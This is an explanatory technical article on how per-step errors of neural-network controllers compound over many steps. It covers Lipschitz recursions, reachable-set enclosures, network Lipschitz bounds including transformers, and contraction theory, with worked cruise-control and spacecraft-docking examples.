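# How error bounds add up when a learned controller runs for many steps

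## What is an error budget for a learned controller?

An error budget limits the total error a system may build up and divides that limit among the parts that produce the error. A learned controller is a function fitted to data, usually a neural network, that chooses a machine's next action. It acts many times in a run. Each action may be slightly wrong, and each later action starts from the state in which the earlier ones left the machine. The controller's error budget divides the limit among the time steps and links the error of a single step to the error of the whole run.

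Most of the theory comes from control engineering, where researchers can write down the machine's equations of motion. One of their standard test problems, adaptive cruise control, is small enough to work through with numbers.

### A car that follows another car

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem from a yearly competition among tools that check neural-network control loops. A car travels at about 30 metres per second, 80 to 100 metres behind a slightly faster one. The lead car suddenly brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The car behind must stay back at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, which comes to 52 metres at its starting speed. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car's acceleration. Every 0.1 seconds, the network receives five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap,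 the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed) and returns a new command. The car must keep the required distance for five seconds.

Control engineers call the system under control the *plant*, which here is the pair of cars. Its *state* is the position, speed and acceleration of each car, six numbers in all. The equations of motion give the next state from the present state and the command. The plant and controller form a *closed loop*, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. If xₜ is the state and uₜ is the command at step t, the plant is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), the controller is uₜ = π(xₜ), and the loop is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

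The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps for which a guarantee should hold. Five seconds at 0.1 seconds a step gives T = 50. Most guarantees have a finite horizon, but *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) certifies a cruise-control loop against collision for an unlimited time. Its method computes the possible states step by step. Within 200 steps, the computed sets reached a fixed point, so further steps added no new states.

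### Why tests on single inputs do not settle the matter

A tester could examine the network alone by feeding it thousands of combinations of speed and distance and comparing each command with a trusted controller's. Engineers call this an open-loop test, and it leaves out the plant.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) models this problem with discrete-time equations. In these equations, if one command is too high by 0.1 metres per second squared, the car's acceleration rises by 0.02 metres per second squared after one step. Its speed first changes after two steps, by 0.002 metres per second, and its position after three, by a fifth of a millimetre. If the network repeated the mistake at all fifty steps and nothing corrected it, the car would finish about one metre too far forward. But the network also receives the altered speed and distance, and its later commands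 depend on them. It may brake slightly harder and cancel the error, or it may respond in a way that adds to it. The tester cannot tell which will happen from a list of errors on single inputs.

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, found this in a harder version of the problem. Their lead car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the starting gap can be as little as six metres above the required distance. With a simplified linear model of the cars, the network kept the safe distance when the lead car started at 27 metres per second or more, and failed at lower speeds. They then added a small friction term to the model without changing the network. The loop now failed at every starting speed they tried, from 24 to 30 metres per second, which they call surprising. The friction alone would set a coasting car back by only about half a metre in five seconds. Their second model also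 runs in continuous time, so friction may not explain the whole difference. For any given input, the network's command was the same in both models, so no open-loop test could have distinguished the safe loop from the unsafe one.

A controller's errors also change the inputs it receives later. *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026) describes how small prediction errors compound until the system leaves the range of its training data. Its remedy is to randomly disturb the expert's demonstrations so that the data include recoveries. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) uses "Action Error" to mean the performance a network loses when its own actions alter the states it was trained on.

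Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank controllers in opposite orders. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), a study of robot controllers that learn from demonstrations, the controller that looked most robust to faulty readings in open loop was the most fragile in closed loop. It seemed robust because it responded sluggishly to the object it had to handle. Across 16 controllers, the open-loop measurement still tracked closed-loop success closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the researchers had to calibrate it on complete runs of other controllers before they could use it to make predictions.

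### The error of one step

An error needs something to be an error *from*. The usual choice is a reference loop, meaning the same plant under a controller that engineers already trust, such as the slower optimising controller that a network often learns to imitate. Start both loops in the same state, run each for one step, and measure the distance between the two resulting states. The *per-step error*, ε, is the largest such distance over all the states in question. If π* is the trusted controller, then

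|f(x, π(x)) − f(x, π*(x))| ≤ ε for every state x in the region.

*Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (Fabiani, 2026) represents a learned controller as the intended controller plus a learning error, which enters the loop as a disturbance at every step. Stability and performance then depend on the size of that error at every state the loop can reach, so a small error at the training samples is not enough.

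After one step the two loops are in different states, and ε alone no longer describes the distance between them. Bounding later distances also requires the *Lipschitz constant*, L, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If L = 1.2 for one step of the loop, two states 1 metre apart are at most 1.2 metres apart a step later. Old errors fade when L is below 1, but when it is above 1 they can grow while new ones arrive, and the growth over a long horizon can be severe. Both ε and L depend on how one measures distance between states that mix metres with metres per second, so a figure for either is hard to interpret without knowing the measure used.

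### Reachable sets and enclosures

A guarantee normally has to cover a range of starting points. In the competition's version of the cruise-control problem, the lead car may start anywhere within a 20-metre stretch and the car behind anywhere within a one-metre stretch. The *reachable set* at step t contains every state the loop can be in at that step. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) defines each reachable set from the one before it, beginning with the set of starting states and applying one step of the loop to every state in the current set to get the next.

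The exact reachable set of a loop containing a neural network usually takes too much computation to find. Tools therefore compute an *enclosure*, a simple set, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states at any step, the loop never enters one during those steps. An enclosure may also overlap unsafe states that no run ever enters, so Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett treat a failed check as inconclusive. Their tool certified the cruise-control loop in half a second. Their discrete-time adaptation of another tool, CROWN-Reach, was inconclusive on the same loop. Sasaki and colleagues report that the original continuous-time CROWN-Reach proved the competition's version of the loop safe in about three seconds.

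### Distance budgets and risk budgets

A *distance budget* limits how far the real run may stray from the reference run. In the cruise-control problem, the smallest starting gap is 79 metres. If the following car held its speed while the lead car braked, the gap would shrink by about 12 metres, leaving roughly 15 metres above the required 52. A distance budget would divide those 15 metres among the fifty steps.

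Dividing the error budget equally among the steps would be a poor choice. In the discrete-time equations, a single command error of 0.1 at the first step moves the final position by about four centimetres if nothing corrects it. The same error in either of the last two steps has no effect on the final position.

A distance budget *composes* when the limits on single steps imply the limit on the run. The per-step limit holds only in some region of states, and proving that the loop stays in that region requires the per-step limit. Working forward one step at a time avoids this circularity. The starting states are known, so one can check ε there and compute an enclosure for step 1, then check ε on that enclosure, and so on to step T. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), for example, replaces a cruise-control network with a smaller one, bounds how far the two networks'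 outputs can differ, and verifies the original using the smaller network's loop, which takes less computation.

Limiting the size of an error helps little when the worst case is large. If a camera misses the lead car altogether, for example, the resulting command may be as wrong as a command can be. A *risk budget* limits the probability of failure instead. Suppose a designer accepts one failed run in a thousand. Dividing that risk equally over fifty steps allows each step a failure probability of one in fifty thousand. The budget composes if keeping every step within its share guarantees that the whole run's failure probability stays below one in a thousand.

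A distance budget covers every run within its assumptions, including the worst, while a risk budget allows some runs to fail and does not limit how badly they fail. Readers can easily mistake the confidence level of a generalization bound, such as those Fabiani derives, for a risk budget. That confidence is over the draw of the training data. If the draw was unlucky, the bound may be wrong for that controller on every run, and further runs will not average out the problem.

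### Valid, tight and useful bounds

A bound is *valid* if the error cannot exceed it in any run that satisfies its assumptions. It is *tight* if it is close to the worst error that can occur. It is *useful* if it settles a decision, which generally means it is smaller than the error the system can tolerate.

An error bound can be valid but too loose to be useful. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of room on either side. A proof that the car stays within 4 metres of the centre line may be correct, even if the car never strays by more than ten centimetres, but it doesn't show that the car stays in its lane.

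The 2026 competition includes a case of this, in which a network steers one spacecraft toward another and must keep it within a speed limit for 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that simulated runs look stable, but that with the tool CORA the computed set "explodes over time" and the check is inconclusive. With another tool, JuliaReach, the entrants could prove that the spacecraft stays within the limit only after they halved the range of starting speeds. The problem with the original range remains unsolved.

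A loose bound can be useful when the safety margin is large. With 15 metres to spare, an enclosure can overstate the car's position by several metres and the proof still succeeds, which may partly explain why the entrants verified the cruise-control case with all four competing tools. The same looseness could easily make a proof fail in the 2020 version, where the gap starts as little as six metres above the limit.

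If the bound is larger than the room, rejecting the controller still requires finding a run that fails. The competition's tables therefore have three verdicts: verified, falsified and unknown. An airplane controller there counts as falsified because three teams each found a run that leaves the safe region. "Unknown" covers both a safe loop with a loose bound and an unsafe loop for which nobody has found a failing run.

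A proof also applies only to the model it assumes. The proofs by Tran and colleagues were correct for the linear car models but no longer applied once the equations included friction.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Designers can also add a *monitor* that checks a stated condition at each step while the loop runs. If the condition fails, the monitor raises an alarm and a simpler, already trusted *fallback controller* takes over. For car-following, the monitor can use the condition in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) that the gap must be at least v²/2B, where v is the closing speed and B the braking strength, so that an emergency stop still avoids a collision. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 10 metres, and the monitor has to raise the alarm before the gap falls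 below that.

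## How does a small error at one step grow over many steps?

The distance between a learned loop and its reference loop depends on how much new error each step adds and how much the loop amplifies or shrinks existing error. A short inequality combines the two.

### The recursion

One step of the reference loop takes state x to G(x) = f(x, π*(x)), and one step of the learned loop takes it to F(x) = f(x, π(x)). Both loops start in the same state. After t steps the learned loop is at xₜ, the reference loop is at yₜ, and the distance between them is eₜ = |xₜ − yₜ|. One step later the distance is |F(xₜ) − G(yₜ)|.

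To bound it, insert a third point, G(xₜ), the state that the trusted controller would have produced from the learned loop's present state. A detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, so

|F(xₜ) − G(yₜ)| ≤ |F(xₜ) − G(xₜ)| + |G(xₜ) − G(yₜ)|.

The term |F(xₜ) − G(xₜ)| compares the two controllers at the same state, so it is at most ε. The term |G(xₜ) − G(yₜ)| compares one loop at two states that are eₜ apart, so it is at most L·eₜ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the reference loop. Together they give

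eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε.

Since e₀ = 0, this gives e₁ ≤ ε, then e₂ ≤ Lε + ε, then e₃ ≤ L²ε + Lε + ε. After t steps,

eₜ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1),

where the last form needs L ≠ 1.

When L is below 1, the sum never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the run. With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.9 the ceiling is 0.1, the level at which the loop removes as much error per step (a tenth of 0.1) as the step adds. When L is exactly 1, old errors persist and new ones pile up, which gives tε. When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. For ε = 0.01:

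| L | Bound after 50 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proves the same three cases for simulated societies in which a small fitted model replaces each language-model agent. It also gives a rule of thumb that, in expanding loops, limiting the one-step error controls the accumulated error for only about 1/ln L steps. For L = 1.1 that is roughly ten steps, when the bound is still less than twice what simply adding the one-step errors would give.

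An engineer can also use the formula to work out how much error each step can have if the total must stay within a limit. The cruise-control problem left about 15 metres to spare over 50 steps. If we simplify by treating the gap as the whole state, the allowed error per step is 1.5 metres for L = 0.9, 30 centimetres for L = 1, 1.3 centimetres for L = 1.1, and a third of a millimetre for L = 1.2.

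### Steps that differ

Real loops do not have the same ε and L at every step. If step k adds at most εₖ and stretches the existing distance by at most Lₖ, three steps give e₃ ≤ L₃L₂ε₁ + L₃ε₂ + ε₃. In general, every later step multiplies an error by its own factor:

eₜ ≤ Σₖ εₖ·Lₖ₊₁·Lₖ₊₂ ⋯ Lₜ.

These products can be used to find which steps need the tightest error limits. With L = 1.1 throughout a 50-step run, the first ten errors make up 62% of the bound, and the first error counts 107 times as much as the last. An expanding loop like this therefore needs its most accurate control early. With L = 0.9, the loop shrinks errors, so the early ones have little effect by the end of the run and the last ten make up 65% of the bound.

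Using one worst-case L for the whole run can make the bound extremely loose. Suppose a loop multiplies the existing error by 1.5 at each of ten difficult steps and by 0.9 at each of the other forty, with ε = 0.01 throughout. If the difficult steps come first, the bound peaks at 1.13 after step ten and falls to 0.12 by step fifty. If they come last, it ends at 6.8. Applying 1.5 to all fifty steps would give a bound of about 12.8 million.

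### Where the per-step limit must hold

The derivation used ε at xₜ, a state of the *learned* loop. So when L belongs to the reference loop, ε must bound the controllers' disagreement at every state the learned loop visits, including those it reaches only because of its own earlier errors. The same requirement arises in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (Yu, Wang and Chen, 2026), where several internal updates of a neural network are replaced with one module that requires less computation. Each replacement must be accurate at the states that earlier replacements produce.

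Engineers often measure ε on the reference controller's runs, where the training data come from, but this can give a false bound on the distance between the two loops. Suppose the reference loop is G(x) = 0.9x and rests at zero, while the learned loop is F(x) = 2x + 0.01 and also starts at zero. On the reference run the two differ by 0.01, and combining that figure with L = 0.9 gives a bound of 0.1 for all time. The learned loop is actually more than 10 away after ten steps, because the two loops differ more as the state moves away from zero.

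A fitted network can also have no finite error bound ε that covers all inputs. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-unit network to reproduce x² for inputs from −1 to 4. It was wrong by up to 0.27 inside that range. Outside its data, a network of this kind continues in a straight line while x² curves away, so the error grows without limit.

The derivation can also use F(yₜ) as its third point instead of G(xₜ). Then ε only has to hold along the reference run, but L must be the constant of the learned loop. Itkin's proof has this form, since he uses the fitted model's L and takes the one-step error along the original society's run. For a learned controller, engineers can record reference runs fairly easily, but they then face the harder task of bounding the sensitivity of a loop that contains a neural network.

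### When the loop really expands

Sometimes the recursion is exact. Let the reference loop be yₜ₊₁ = 1.1yₜ and the learned loop xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + 0.01, both starting at zero. Every inequality in the derivation becomes an equality, and the loops are 11.6 apart after 50 steps. No analysis can therefore prove a smaller bound for this case. To reduce the gap, the engineer has to make each step more accurate, shorten the run, or change the controller so that the loop stops expanding.

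This worst case requires every error to push in the same direction, but the distance also grows exponentially with the horizon under milder assumptions. If the errors alternate in sign, the distance after 50 steps is 0.55. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically produce a distance of about 2.6, and a single error of 0.01 at the first step grows to 1.07 even if all the later steps are perfect. When L = 1, by contrast, cancellation helps a lot. After 50 steps, alternating errors leave a distance of zero and random errors leave about 0.07, compared with a worst case of 0.5.

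### When the bound is loose

With more than one state variable, the bound can be far larger than any error the loop produces. L is the most that one step can stretch an error in any direction. Multiplying these values across steps assumes that each step stretches errors most in the same direction as the step before it.

When a spacecraft drifts along a line, its position changes every second by its velocity, and its velocity stays the same. Apart from small orbital terms, the docking model in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) has this form along each axis when the thrusters are off. One step multiplies the Euclidean distance between two states, measured over position and velocity, by at most 1.618. Raising that factor to the fiftieth power gives about 28 billion. But a velocity error of one metre per second shifts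 the craft's position by only 50 metres in 50 seconds, and the largest factor over all fifty steps together is about 50.02.

The *norm* of a linear map is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. In the spacecraft example, multiplying the norms of the individual steps gives 28 billion, while the combined map for all the steps has a norm of 50.02. An analyst can narrow this gap by computing the norm of many steps together, or by choosing another measure of distance, since some loops that expand under the ordinary measure contract under a different one.

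### How adding sensitivities discards the controller's help

The bound can also become loose within a single step, when an analyst bounds the plant and the controller separately. For example, the state of the plant xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ grows by 20% a step without control. Adding the controller uₜ = −0.5xₜ gives xₜ₊₁ = 0.7xₜ, so the combined loop shrinks every difference by 30% a step.

Now suppose the analyst knows only the sensitivities of the parts. The plant multiplies a difference in state by 1.2 and a difference in command by 1, and the controller's Lipschitz constant is 0.5. In the worst case the effects add, so the loop's constant is at most 1.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.7. With ε = 0.01, the 20-step bound is about 0.033 for a factor of 0.7 and about 580 for a factor of 1.7.

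Both bounds are valid, but the larger one does not use the minus sign in the controller. The controller uₜ = +0.5xₜ also has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, and it makes the loop expand by a factor of 1.7 per step. A bound based only on the Lipschitz constant has to cover both controllers. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes the same problem in tools that feed a network's full range of outputs into the plant. Such an analysis in effect treats the controller as an adversary, so it misses the ways the controller helps.

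For this plant, a better estimate of the controller's constant would not help either. The sum is at least 1.2 even for a controller that does nothing, and a controller that stabilises the plant needs a constant above 0.2. Adding sensitivities can therefore never show that a controller stabilises a plant that expands by itself.

Adding the plant's factor and the controller's constant can give a useful bound when the plant already shrinks differences. If the plant's own factor were 0.6, any controller with a constant below 0.4 would keep the loop's factor below 1, whatever the sign of the controller's response. The bound then depends on how tightly the controller's constant is estimated. In the original example, an estimate of 5 instead of 0.5 would raise the loop's factor to 6.2 and the 20-step bound to more than ten trillion.

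### Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

Each layer of a standard network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. It then applies an *activation function* to each number separately, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so a layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and the whole network can multiply it by at most the product of these norms.

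The product takes little time to compute, but it has the same misalignment problem as a product over time steps. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trained small networks on synthetic data with only two inputs, so that they could search a grid for the steepest point. They compared the slope there with the product and with the estimate from their own method, SeqLip, which works out how far each activation layer can line up the directions of neighbouring matrices.

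| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Steepest point found on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

When the number of layers rose from four to ten, the steepest slope less than tripled, while the product grew almost 600-fold. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the product was 36 million. Nobody knew how far that was from its actual steepest slope, because a grid search is impossible with so many inputs.

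Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all such networks unless P = NP. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete even for a much simpler class, networks with one hidden layer whose output is the plain sum of their ReLU units. When the number of inputs is small and fixed, enumeration solves these shallow cases in polynomial time, which helps with controllers that read only a few sensors.

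### Semidefinite bounds

Most of the better upper bounds build on LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). LipSDP uses the fact that common activation functions never decrease. If the input to a ReLU rises by Δv, its output rises by some Δφ between 0 and Δv, so Δφ(Δv − Δφ) cannot be negative.

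LipSDP writes this inequality for every neuron, multiplies each by a weight that is zero or positive, and adds them up. It then looks for weights and a number ρ such that

|Δoutput|² − ρ|Δinput|² + (the weighted sum) ≤ 0

for all possible values of the differences. Since the weighted sum is never negative, |Δoutput|² can be at most ρ|Δinput|², and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. Finding the smallest such ρ is a *semidefinite program*, a kind of optimisation over matrices that standard software solves reliably at moderate size.

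Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, illustrate the gain with a function of the form σ(μx) − σ(λx), where σ is an activation function. Suppose μ = 3 and λ = 2. If an analyst knows only that the slope of σ lies between −1 and 1, the two terms might reinforce each other, so the Lipschitz bound is 5. If the slope is known to lie between 0 and 1, the terms can only offset each other, so the bound is 3. The smaller bound comes from keeping track of signs, as it did in the loop with factor 0.7.

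These methods can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant. Kuang and colleagues build a two-neuron network that computes y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of norms is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0. A method that lets each neuron's slope vary freely between 0 and 1 cannot produce this value. Semidefinite methods also leave out the biases, which determine whether neurons are steep at the same input or at different ones, so their bounds must cover the worst arrangement.

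The LipSDP variant that links every pair of neurons looked almost exact in the 2019 experiments. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes later counterexamples and uses only the version with one weight per neuron.

Computing time is the other limitation. In the 2019 tests, the version with one weight per neuron took five seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and twelve minutes for 3,000. Recently, researchers have mostly tried to split the large matrix problem into small ones. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that LipSDP still gave the least conservative bounds with a polynomial-time guarantee, but that it and its descendants scaled much worse than the simple product.

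The benefit of the extra effort varies enormously. Kuang and colleagues cite cases in which the product of norms is a hundred times too large, and others in which it is more than 10²⁰ times too large. Yet on a three-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, they got a bound of 26.8 from the product and 17.9 from ECLipsE, a layer-by-layer semidefinite method, which took almost five minutes. Rescaling the weights, without changing what the network computes, lowered the product to 21.9 in half a minute.

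The task is easier for an engineer who can still choose the network. The same researchers trained networks with sine and cosine activations under a limit on the product of norms. At most of the limits they tested, these networks classified images with lower loss than networks built around semidefinite bounds. It therefore seems sensible to choose the required constant before training, although a controller must still be sensitive enough to do its job.

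### Local bounds

Unlike a global constant, which covers all inputs, including ones the machine will never encounter, a local constant covers only a region. On a small region, many neurons have a fixed slope. A ReLU's slope is 1 if its input stays positive throughout the region and 0 if its input stays negative.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) works through a network one layer at a time. At each layer, it uses information from earlier layers to narrow the range of possible slopes for each neuron, then solves a small semidefinite problem. The amount of computation grows only linearly with depth. On very small regions, the certified bounds come close to the exact slope at the region's centre. On large regions, much of this advantage disappears because most neurons can switch on or off somewhere inside the region.

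The recursion allows a different L at each step, so it can use local constants. Each constant is valid only while both runs are inside its region, so the analyst has to work forward one step at a time, as with ε. If the bound outgrows the region, the analyst needs a larger one, which usually has a larger constant that makes the bound grow faster.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have only local constants unless a designer changes the architecture. A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors, one for each token, or piece of text. In its *attention* layers, each token's output is a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on products between the vectors. Because the inputs affect both the weights and the values being averaged, the slope grows with the size of the inputs.

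In a simplified case, a token with value q takes a weighted average of two others with values R and −R, where each weight is proportional to the exponential of q times that token's value. The output is R·tanh(Rq), and its slope at q = 0 is R². The slope is 100 when R = 10 and 10,000 when R = 100, so no single constant bounds the slope for all inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) credits the general result to Kim and colleagues (2021) and argues that it matters little in practice, because a model's possible inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded.

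A finite Lipschitz constant can still be too large to give a useful error bound. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a result that, for inputs of bounded size, the Lipschitz constant of attention scales with the square root of the number of tokens. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the bound for one layer by ten, and the bound for twelve layers by up to a trillion. Transformers also add each block's input to its output, so a block with constant L contributes a factor of 1 + L. If every block had a constant of 1, forty-eight blocks in a row would give a bound of about 3 × 10¹⁴.

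Some researchers build the limit into the model. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of the core attention operation by the larger of 1 and the product of two sizes, that of the vectors it averages and that of the vectors it compares. This matches the R² of the simplified case, and vectors of length one keep the bound at 1. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a different architecture whose attention layers have a constant of 1 on a bounded set of inputs, provided that a step-size parameter suits that set. Other researchers leave standard attention unchanged and bound it locally, as *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) does for separate attention blocks. If the loop's state were text, the recursion would also need a distance between texts, and none of these results settles how to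 measure it.

### Analysing the plant and the network together

Even a good constant for the network is a single number, and adding it to the plant's sensitivity again discards the signs. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this loss in their spacecraft docking problem. A conventional linear controller steers the craft, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The thrusters may deliver up to 5% more or less force than commanded.

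Wang and colleagues bounded the loop's *incremental gain*, which compares two runs that differ only in the disturbances to their thrust. If the gain is at most g, the square root of the summed squared differences in state is at most g times the square root of the summed squared differences in disturbance. An analysis that kept every neuron and the plant in one semidefinite program gave a bound of 1.15. Reducing the network to a single Lipschitz constant gave 1.79 with the best available estimate of that constant and up to 2.10 with faster estimates. Their own method, which keeps part of the coupling between plant and network, gave 1.23.

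A gain bound can replace the recursion when the controller's error acts as a disturbance to the thrust. If the error is at most 0.01 newtons at each of 50 steps and the gain is g, the state moves by at most g × 0.01 × √50. That is 0.081 for a gain of 1.15 and 0.127 for a gain of 1.79, in units that mix metres with metres per second. This bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, much more slowly than the exponential bound for an expanding loop.

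The full analysis does not scale to deep networks. In tests on synthetic loops with 50 neurons per layer, it ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop once the network had 80 layers. The partial method still worked at 5,000 layers. For one of the synthetic loops, it gave a gain of 6.92, compared with 7.61 from the single constant.

Using a single constant thus loosened the bound by about 10% on that loop and 56% in the docking problem, compared with a factor of roughly 17,000 in the example with 0.7 and 1.7. The docking figure is probably this small partly because the analysis treats the linear controller as part of the plant, with its signs intact, and uses a constant only for the network's correction. If the network had to do all the stabilising, reducing it to one number would probably loosen the bound much more.

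## When does a control loop shrink its own errors?

If each step of a loop multiplies every difference between two states by at most some L below 1, the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the run. Few real loops meet that condition when differences are measured as ordinary distance. For example, when a controller slows down a car that is going slightly too fast, the car's position error grows while its speed error shrinks. *Contraction theory* involves looking for a different measure of distance, one in which every step shrinks every difference. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine set it out in 1998, in *On contraction analysis for non-linear systems*.

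### From two nearby runs to a condition on a matrix

If two runs of the reference loop G start a very small displacement δ apart, at x and x + δ, their displacement one step later is approximately J(x)δ. The *Jacobian* J(x) is the matrix of rates at which each component of the next state changes with each component of the current one. The runs get closer in ordinary distance if |J(x)δ| ≤ L|δ| for every δ, with L below 1.

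To change the distance, multiply each displacement by an invertible matrix Θ before measuring it. The squared length of Θδ is δᵀMδ, where M = ΘᵀΘ, and engineers call M the *metric*. This weighted length shrinks by at least the factor L if

JᵀMJ ≼ L²M,

where A ≼ B means that δᵀAδ ≤ δᵀBδ for every δ. The metric may also vary from state to state. The left side then uses M at the next state, and the right side uses M at the present one.

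The argument so far covers only runs that are extremely close together. For two runs that start far apart, we can join their starting states with a curve and cut it into tiny pieces. One step of the loop moves the whole curve and shrinks each piece by at least the factor L, so the whole curve shrinks by at least L too. If we define the distance between two states as the length of the shortest curve between them, that distance also shrinks by at least L. The matrix condition must hold at every point of the curve, so the argument may not apply when a loop contracts only in part of its range.

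*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) also gives the converse. If all runs of a smooth system converge exponentially toward one another, some metric satisfies the condition, although it may be hard to find.

Contraction brings runs closer together but doesn't determine where they go. In one of the tutorial's examples, dx/dt = −x + eᵗ, any two runs approach each other exponentially while both grow without bound. A contracting loop therefore keeps a machine safe only if the reference run is itself safe by some margin.

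### A loop that expands in one distance and contracts in another

Suppose the difference between two runs consists of a position difference p and a velocity difference v. In suitable units, each step halves both and then adds the old velocity difference to the position:

p′ = 0.5p + v and v′ = 0.5v.

The Jacobian has rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). If two runs start with the same p but with v differing by 1, the ordinary distance between them goes from 1 to 1.12, then 1.03, then 0.76. One step can stretch a difference by a factor of at most 1.207. With this factor and ε = 0.01, the recursion from the previous section gives a bound of about 590 after 50 steps.

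If velocity counts four times as heavily as position, the distance is √(p² + 16v²), and the metric M is diagonal with entries 1 and 16. The distances between the same two runs are then 4, 2.24, 1.41 and 0.90, and any difference in position and velocity shrinks to at most 64% of its weighted length at each step.

A per-step error of 0.01 in ordinary distance can be as large as 0.04 in the weighted distance, if it is all in the velocity. The weighted bound is therefore 0.04/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.11. The largest error this loop can build up is about 0.053. The weighted bound is about twice that error, and the unweighted bound is 11,000 times that error.

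In general, let m̲ and m̄ be numbers such that m̲|δ|² ≤ δᵀMδ ≤ m̄|δ|² for every displacement and every state. Converting an error into the weighted distance and the result back again costs a factor of √(m̄/m̲). The ratio m̄/m̲ is the metric's *condition number*, which is 16 in the example, so the cost is 4. A heavier weight on velocity makes the loop contract faster but raises this cost:

| Weight on velocity | Largest factor per step | Cost of conversion | Ceiling for ε = 0.01 |
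|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.207 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.694 | 3 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.552 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 100 | 2.0 |

The metric with the fastest contraction thus gives the worst finite bound in the table. CV-STEM, one of the methods that Tsukamoto and colleagues review, chooses the metric that minimises the ceiling, and its objective includes the condition number.

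### The bound for a learned controller

The tutorial states its main results in continuous time, where the contraction condition becomes

Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM ≼ −2αM.

J is now the Jacobian of the state's rate of change under the trusted controller, and Ṁ is the rate at which the metric changes along the run. Without errors, the weighted distance between two runs falls at least as fast as e^(−αt), where α is the *contraction rate*.

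Replacing the trusted controller with a learned one changes the state's rate of change by some amount Δ. Suppose that |Δ| ≤ ε₀ + ε₁|e|, where e is the difference between the real state and the target state. So ε₀ is the part of the learning error that may be present even when the machine is exactly on target, and ε₁ says how quickly the error may grow as the machine strays. Let d̄ be the largest outside disturbance, such as wind. Tsukamoto and colleagues then prove that

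|e(t)| ≤ (V(0)/√m̲)·e^(−α′t) + ((ε₀ + d̄)/α′)·√(m̄/m̲)·(1 − e^(−α′t)), with α′ = α − ε₁√(m̄/m̲).

V(0) is the weighted length of a path between the two starting states, so the first term is the initial error, which decays towards zero. The second term rises towards an upper limit proportional to ε₀ + d̄. Without disturbances, halving ε₀ halves this limit.

For example, take α = 0.5 per second, a condition number of 16, ε₀ = 0.01 and no disturbances. If ε₁ is zero, the ceiling is 0.08. If ε₁ is 0.05, the rate α′ drops to 0.3 and the ceiling rises to 0.13. At ε₁ = 0.125, the rate reaches zero and there is no ceiling. A larger condition number raises the ceiling directly and also makes ε₁ reduce the rate more.

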